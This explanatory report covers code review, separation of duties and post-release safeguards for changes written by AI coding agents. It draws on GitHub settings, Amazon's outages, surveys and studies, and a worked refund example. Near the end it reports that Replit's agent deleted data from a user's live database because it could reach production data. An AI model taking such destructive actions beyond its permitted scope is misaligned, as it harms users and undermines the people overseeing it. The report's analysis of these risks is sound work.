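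An approval can also go out of date. If a reviewer approves the refund change on Monday and the agent rewrites the retry code on Tuesday, nobody has approved the new retry code. GitHub can cancel approvals when new code is added, and can require someone other than the last person to add code to approve the latest version. These settings are more important with agents, but also more tiresome, because an agent may push five corrections in an hour. A reviewer approving the same change for the sixth time will probably not reread all of it.

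A reviewer's objection can block a merge until somebody dismisses it. Since July 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to choose which people, teams and apps may dismiss objections (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). GitLab has similar approval settings, including one that bars anyone who added code to a change from approving it. But an administrator can usually change or bypass all of these rules, and so can an agent with administrator access. Agents should therefore have accounts without that access.

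### Separation of duties when one person directs the agent

Separation of duties is an old principle in accounting, where the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it. In software, it gives a second person a chance to notice mistakes and prevents an employee from slipping harmful code into the product alone.

If a developer runs a coding agent on her own computer and submits the result from her own account, GitHub treats her as the author and won't let her approve it. If the agent submits the change from its own account, GitHub records the agent as the author. The developer's approval could then pass for an independent review, although she wrote the instructions and may want the change merged as much as any author would.

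GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. A developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count her approval towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve the change. Under this rule, the many agent pull requests that only the requesting developer looks at would fail even a one-approval requirement. Teams that give other agents their own accounts should check whether the same protection applies.

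Agents can now approve changes too. GitHub lets a team count Copilot's approval as one of those required for a pull request (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This is off by default, and new code cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full review to pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent and removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

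A team that uses both features should prevent Copilot from supplying the only approval for code that Copilot wrote. The reviewing agent may miss the same problems as the writing agent. An employee who can edit both agents' instructions could also commit fraud by getting a harmful change written and approved without involving anyone else. Requiring an approval from a named team prevents this, as long as every member of that team is a person.

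A company can test whether duties are really separated by asking whether anyone other than the person directing the agent had the chance and the authority to stop the change. If nobody did, one person controlled the change, however many accounts approved it. That may be acceptable for a spelling correction, but the company should record the change as unreviewed.

By default, a person must also give separate approval before GitHub runs automatic checks on Copilot's changes, because these checks can have access to passwords and other secrets. The wait delays Copilot's test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gave administrators the option to skip this step, with a warning about the risk. The shop might skip it for its public help pages and keep it for the payment service.

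### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's online store couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained on the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in one week, including one that lasted six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

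The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a meeting about the outages on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault did widespread damage, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the note as also mentioning new uses of generative AI that still lacked fully established safeguards. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

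Amazon rejects most of this account. It says in a statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. The company denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. It describes the meeting as a routine weekly one and adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

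Other reporting makes the denial harder to assess. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, then reported that during a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

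Much of the reporting would be consistent if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, with or without AI. Amazon could then have tightened its approvals and still truthfully denied introducing a new rule for users of AI tools. But the Financial Times and Amazon would still contradict each other on whether anyone ordered senior sign-off for AI-assisted work.

Senior sign-off might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects with AI. It could have worked only if the engineer's action had been submitted for approval and the senior engineer had known that the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would have helped with or without sign-off. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes also depends on engineers reporting their use of AI, and once they use it for nearly everything, senior engineers have to review nearly every change.

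Amazon had already added an approval step after a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, while Amazon blamed user error. The new step was "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

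Amazon doesn't appear to have published any figures on whether these measures reduced outages. Later remarks by Amazon employees suggest doubts about relying on approval. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says that some people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer review the code at all. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI decisions a broken model because people are inconsistent. Neither remark shows how often approvals fail, but requiring a second approver won't help much if neither person reads the code.

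### Open-source projects and the cost of review

Open-source projects have less control over authors than companies do. Anyone can submit a change, and a contributor who loses interest may never answer the reviewer's questions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners published in October 2026, cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up almost half of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. Projects still want newcomers, since some become maintainers.

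Some projects have therefore written rules for AI-assisted contributions. According to the survey paper, Hora and Robbes found such policies in 118 of 1,000 very popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Other projects restrict or reject AI-generated work because they are unsure about its origin, its quality or who will take responsibility for it.

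Disclosure rules are easy to evade, because a maintainer usually can't prove that a contributor used AI. They can still help honest contributors do what the project wants. Another study cited in the paper found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects with explicit policies, though projects that write policies may have more attentive maintainers.

The survey suggests that much of the extra work falls to reviewers when contributors leave out explanations and tests. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had seen more pull requests needing review. A quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, and another third called them a minor one. One respondent wrote that the arrangement feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers call this burden "reviewability debt". It arises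 when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or future owner is unclear, so the reviewer has to work these out.

Many reviewers now ask the contributor to do more of that work first. Before reading an AI-written change in detail, 67% want the automatic checks or tests to pass, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 65%, was a vague description. When reviewers suspect that a newcomer has submitted AI output and may not come back, 56% ask the newcomer to show that they understand the change before review, while only 13% close pull requests that look like unmodified AI output.

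When the researchers asked for one new team rule, 30 of the 171 usable answers proposed controls on volume. Examples included capping how many AI-written pull requests a contributor may have open at once and requiring contributors to discuss an idea before sending code. A cap on all pull requests is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, because the site can count them without anyone having to work out who or what wrote the code.

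The survey didn't measure reviewing time. Its respondents answered as reviewers, and contributors might describe the division of work differently. Strict entry rules could also keep out the newcomers that projects need. Another study the paper cites, covering 294 projects, found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Newcomers can still earn trust. Among survey respondents, 82% said that responding professionally to the first comments counted strongly in a newcomer's favour, while 23% said the same of an active GitHub profile.

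### Payments and aviation

In regulated industries, a company may also have to prove to an outsider that it reviewed and tested a change. The standards for payment cards and aircraft software predate coding agents, but their rules on independence still apply to agent-written code.

The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4 requires them to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release, which they can do with automatic tools. If people do the review, the reviewer must know about secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. For every change to a live system, the organisation must also document the reason, the effect on security and the approval. It must test that the change doesn't weaken security, and have a way to return to a secure state if the change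 fails.

The shop leaves card payments to an outside company, so parts of the standard may not apply to it. If they do, the safest reading is that the developer who directed the agent is the code's author. Under that reading, she can't review the code herself, and a second agent under her control doesn't add an independent person. Meta's RADAR avoids a similar question about the US law on financial reporting by sending all code covered by that law to human reviewers.

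Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software meets their safety rules. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, where a failure could cause a crash, the developer must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. In verification, independence means that someone other than an item's developer checks it, though a tool can sometimes do an equivalent check.

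DO-178C also requires traceability, which links every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and links the code back to a requirement. An option that an agent added unasked would stand out because no requirement explains it. Traceability wouldn't expose the shop's fault (d), however, because nobody had written the finance rule as a requirement.

Testing at the highest level has to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the shop's program must block a refund if the amount is above 1,000 euros and finance hasn't approved it. Three tests would be enough:

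| Amount | Approved by finance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 euros | No | Blocked |
| 500 euros | No | Paid |
| 1,500 euros | Yes | Paid |

The first and second tests differ only in the amount, and the first and third differ only in the approval. A test suite could run every line and still leave out one of these cases.

An agent could write aircraft software under these rules, provided that people and approved tools verify its output in the usual way. A company that trusted the agent enough to skip some of that verification would first have to qualify it, which means showing that it does the job reliably. That would be hard with a language model, because it can answer the same request differently each time and its maker regularly replaces it. Agents may therefore greatly reduce the cost of writing such software but save little on verification.

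### Responsibility without control

Kerner reports that respondents to the LeadDev survey were asked who answers for how a change behaves in use if one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

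Naming the requester as the person responsible for the code makes sense when the requester is an engineer, who can read the code, split it into smaller parts or decide not to submit it. The shop's support manager can't judge whether a retry would make the same payment twice. She can answer for her request, but an engineer has to take responsibility for the code. Many respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* want that engineer named before they start reviewing.

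Approvers may also lack the understanding that their approval implies. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% understand the purpose of a change without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

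An approver who receives 40 changes a day but has time to read only ten can't prevent most of the faults in them, yet she is recorded as approving all 40. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The approver takes the blame for a failure she had little power to stop, which protects the people who designed the process. The company also gets less safety than its approval records suggest.

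Limiting how many changes each person may approve deals with this most directly. If an engineer has 90 minutes a day for approvals and a payment change takes 30 minutes to read properly, she can answer for three such changes. The fourth has to wait or go to someone else who knows the payment code. If someone decides to merge it anyway, that person should answer for it instead of the engineer. The limit also has to cover the size of changes, or authors will combine three into one. Managers may dislike the delay, but without a limit, reading time is just as short and the shortage is harder to see.

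Audits of samples can show whether approvals mean anything. Each month, an experienced engineer who had no part in the original reviews could reread a random selection of approved changes. Suppose a share q of approved changes contains a serious fault, and the auditor finds such a fault with probability d. In a sample of n changes, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − q × d)ⁿ

If 5% of approved changes have a serious fault and the auditor catches half of the faulty changes they examine, a sample of 60 has a 78% chance of revealing at least one. If only 0.5% have such a fault, the chance falls to 14%. Audits are therefore much better at exposing widespread carelessness than at finding rare faults. The shop would still want to review every change to its payment service, but could sample changes that do less damage when they fail.

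Targets for review depth are the riskiest of these remedies, because reviewers can meet most of them without reading more carefully. If the shop required a written comment on 60% of pull requests, reviewers could reach the target by asking for clearer variable names. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could do harm. Terkowitz prefers to measure long-term outcomes, but admits that these arrive late and are hard to measure, and that the simpler counts have so far correlated well with results.

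A better rule would specify what the approver has to check. For a change to refunds, a shop could require the approver to write down what happens when the card company refuses a payment or replies late, and who approves large amounts. An auditor could then compare her answers with the code. She could still copy the answers from the agent's description, but she would be signing specific statements that somebody might check.

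The approver's managers should answer for her working conditions. If the shop's technology chief orders twice as many changes without giving reviewers more time, that decision is part of the cause when a reviewer approves a change without reading it and a double payment goes through.

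## Faults that pass the checks, and how they are caught after release

Before anyone can answer for a double payment, somebody has to notice it. How long that takes depends mostly on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | When it usually shows | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate breakage, such as a failed order or a wrong total | Hours to weeks | Error counts, complaints, reverts, follow-up fixes |
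| Security fault, such as a missing access check | When somebody attacks or looks for it, perhaps years later | Scans, trial attacks, outside reports, unusual use of data |
| Loss of structure: duplicated or tangled code, or code nobody understands | Months | Complexity and duplication scores, time needed for later changes |

The refund change has faults of all three kinds. The screen's direct use of the payments database (a) weakens the structure. The missing finance approval (d) is closest to a security fault, because a dishonest employee could exploit it. The ignored refusals (b) and double refunds (c) are breakages, but people will notice them later than most because the screen reports success.

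### Breakage soon after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests in popular GitHub projects for 30 days and looked for later pull requests that repaired them. They first collected every fix that edited one of the same files, then used a language model, which they checked against human judgement, to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Of the agents' changes, 22.9% had a later fix in the same file, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself.

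In the period when the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's needed such a repair. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half the repairs came within a week, and the agent that made the change usually wrote the repair too.

Two other studies found less difference between agents and people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found reverts within 90 days for 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Three more agents were close to the human rate. But the method searches the history of a change's most-edited file for messages that look like reverts, so it may count reverts of someone else's work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people and found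 that agents introduced bugs about as often or slightly less. The tool they used to trace bugs to their origin had a precision of 0.39 in an earlier test, so about six in ten of the changes it identified had not introduced the bug. Errors on that scale could easily hide a real difference.

The study of follow-up fixes deserves the most weight because it checked whether each repair was related to the original change. It points to about 13 extra repairs per 1,000 merges, a modest difference. Some of these may be small repairs that developers who don't use agents wouldn't bother to submit. All three studies draw on the same collection of public pull requests, mostly from 2025, so they don't independently confirm each other and can't show how current agents perform.

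Data from companies are no clearer. He and colleagues found that reverts didn't become more common at the company that ordered a doubling of output. But Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), based on records from 22,000 developers, reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9% as teams went from their lowest to their highest use of AI. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports 16% more merged pull requests per developer, so the figures probably come from different groups of teams. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, also didn't adjust for pull request size, which grew by 51%.

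### Security faults

Comparisons of the security of agents' and people's code have produced opposite results. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for eight types of risky pattern, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people, so there was more text in which a pattern could appear.

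A study by the code-review company CodeRabbit found the reverse. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, automated review of 470 pull requests produced about 1.5 times as many security findings for AI-assisted changes as for human ones. Gaps in error handling, such as fault (b), were nearly twice as common. The tool's findings weren't confirmed as faults, and they cover code submitted for review, so they don't show how much of it got through.

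Neither method is good at finding missing protections, such as finance's approval of large refunds.

Some widely quoted figures don't include a comparison with human-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another in which 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI contained a detectable weakness. These rates are high enough to justify checking the code, but they don't show whether people would have done better.

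How security faults spread may matter as much as how often agents introduce them. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined code from the top 1,000 GitHub projects and more than 7,000 changes linked to publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Almost identical insecure code appeared in unrelated projects, probably because their developers used the same models. Faults from AI lasted longer and reached more files where review was shallow. The study used a detector to identify AI-written code, so some of its labels will be wrong.

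Agents can also copy faults within a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents' new code can be much less secure when the existing code is insecure. If the shop's faulty retry stays in place, an agent that later adds payouts for gift cards could copy it. Whoever fixes the original fault should therefore search for copies.

### Slow loss of structure

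The best-known evidence on structure concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the settings files that Cursor users store with their code to identify 806 open-source projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between projects, but it assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

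Projects using Cursor added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but this increase disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30%, and code complexity, which is scored by the number of branches, loops and nested conditions, rose by 42%. Both remained high. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

Much of the increase in complexity came from having more code, but Cursor projects were still about 9% more complex than other projects of the same size and pace of growth. He and colleagues also estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the amount of code added the next month by 64.5%. But complexity would have had to triple to cancel out the speed gain from Cursor, so it can't be the only reason the gain disappeared. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

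Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests. Complexity rose by 35% in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools and by 43% in those that already used AI editors, while duplication again hardly changed. Only the first group had a lasting gain in speed. In the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't explain all of the increase.

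A merge isn't good evidence that code is well structured either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The most common new problems were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain.

Higher complexity matters mainly if it makes later work harder. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality.

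Random assignment makes this experiment a better test of whether AI-assisted code slows down the next developer. But it covered only one round of changes to one application in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common. Both results can be true, because a single AI-assisted feature may be as easy to extend as any other, while months of rapid additions may leave a project larger and more complex. Neither study tested how well a team understands its system after a year in which agents wrote most of the code.

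### What the outage surveys asked

Several surveys give the impression that AI-written code causes outages almost everywhere. In one, 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. The respondents worked on critical software at large US and UK companies and answered in July and August 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells tools that trace the causes of bugs (InfoQ, 2026, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*).

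Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders that Censuswide ran in March 2026. One in four respondents reported a complete outage directly caused by AI-generated code, as did 40% of those at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Qodo, which sells AI code review, connects the higher rate at large companies to missing automatic gates, but these companies also run more systems and probably have more outages of every kind.

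The main weakness of these questions is that a single incident is enough for a "yes". Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. It would be the same for handwritten changes with the same failure rate. The headline figures from Undo and Qodo don't include a comparison with handwritten code.

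"Linked to" is also broad enough to cover Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, which by the company's account involved no AI-written code.

Other companies' surveys ask respondents for estimates they can hardly make. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), which surveyed 200 operations leaders, states that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging after release. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of respondents reported more incidents when AI-generated code ships. Both companies sell tools for monitoring or debugging live systems. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many engineering leaders have seen such failures, but not of how often AI-written changes fail.

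### Limiting harm after release

Teams can limit the damage from faults they didn't find. In *AI code quality*, Hall (2026) advises them to put a change behind a switch where practical, release it to a small group first and watch what happens.

The switch, usually called a feature flag, is a setting that the program checks before it runs the new code. The shop could merge the bulk refund code with the flag off, then turn the flag on for three of its 30 support staff. If something went wrong, the shop could turn the feature off within seconds without changing any code.

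A team can also release a whole new version of the software in stages, installing it on perhaps 1% of servers, then 10%, then all of them. Monitoring compares the new version with the old one on measures such as errors and response times. If a measure passes a set limit, automatic rollback restores the old version. Rollback can fail if the new version has already changed stored data into a form that the old one can't read. It may also come too late for a hidden fault like the one behind Microsoft's November outage.

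Catching these faults after release depends on measuring the right thing. When the shop pays a refund twice, the card company replies "paid" and the error count stays at zero. To notice the fault, the shop would have to compare the refunds it approved with the payments that left its account. Hall wants every pull request to include a plan for how the team will recognise a bad change after release and undo it. For the refund screen, working out how to recognise a bad change might have led someone to suggest this comparison.

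Suppose the support staff issue 400 refunds a day, averaging 40 euros, and the card company replies late to 2% of them. If everyone uses the new screen, about eight customers a day get paid twice. The expected loss is:

Loss = refunds per day × share of staff with the feature × chance of a double payment × days until someone stops it × average refund

| Release | When the shop finds the fault | Double refunds | Overpaid |
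|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at once | After 30 days, in the monthly accounts | 240 | 9,600 euros |
| Three staff for a week, then everyone | After 30 days, in the monthly accounts | About 190 | About 7,600 euros |
| All staff at once | The same day, by comparing payments | 8 | 320 euros |
| Three staff | The first day it happens, by comparing payments | 1 or 2 | 40 to 80 euros |

If nobody compares the payments, the shop sees no problem in the week-long trial and gives the screen to everyone, so the trial saves only about a fifth of the money. The trial also has to last several days. With three staff issuing about 40 refunds a day, there is a 45% chance of no double refund on the first day, but only a 2% chance of none in five days.

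These are averages, and a bad day could cost much more. If a product recall leads one employee to refund 1,000 orders just as the card company slows down, the shop could overpay 40,000 euros in minutes. If the payment service caps refunds through the new screen at 2,000 euros a day, counting retries, the shop can't overpay more than that in a day, even if nobody is watching.

### What nobody can roll back

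After a double refund, the shop has to work out which customers it paid twice, write to them and probably accept that some won't reply. Hall gives almost the same fault, a payment retry without a unique reference, as an example of an agent's change that looks reasonable in review.

A team can restore deleted data only from a copy, which may lack anything users entered later. In 2025, Replit acknowledged that its agent, which builds applications for users, had deleted data from a user's application database. Hall writes that Replit restored the data, but the application could have been broken in the meantime. The agent could reach live data because Replit hadn't separated it well enough from development data. Replit now separates the two by default.

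Leaked secrets are even harder to recover from. If a change publishes the shop's access key for the card company, deleting the line doesn't help, because somebody may already have copied it. The shop can cancel the key and get a new one, but it can't retrieve customer records that someone has downloaded.

These actions need protection that works before the harm occurs. Agents that only write code don't need access to live payment systems or permission to delete customer data. Hall also recommends requiring separate authorisation for releases that change stored data, and rehearsing the recovery. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible. The shop could hold bulk refunds for an hour before sending them, or mark records as deleted and erase them a month later.

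### When corrections are cheap

OpenAI's team justified its small number of merge gates by arguing that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting wastes a lot of time. The findings on follow-up fixes partly support this, since repairs often came within a week and agents wrote most of the repairs to their own changes. But writing the repair may be the smallest part of dealing with a fault. For example, the double refund needs only a few lines of code to fix, but recovering the money could take weeks.

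The argument for catching faults after release holds when users notice a fault quickly, undoing the change restores what they had before, and little harm happens in between. This is true of most page layouts, internal reports and early test versions such as OpenAI's product. It is much less true of payments, access rights, medical software or anything that deletes data. The argument applies poorly to security faults, even when the repair is one line, because the first person to notice may be an attacker.

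The argument holds for structural faults only if the team actually corrects them. A screen that reads the payments database directly is easy to change in its first week, but after a year ten other screens may contain code copied from it.

Waiting two days for a careful review of the bulk refund code means refunding orders one at a time for two more days, which is a minor inconvenience compared with asking 240 customers to return money.
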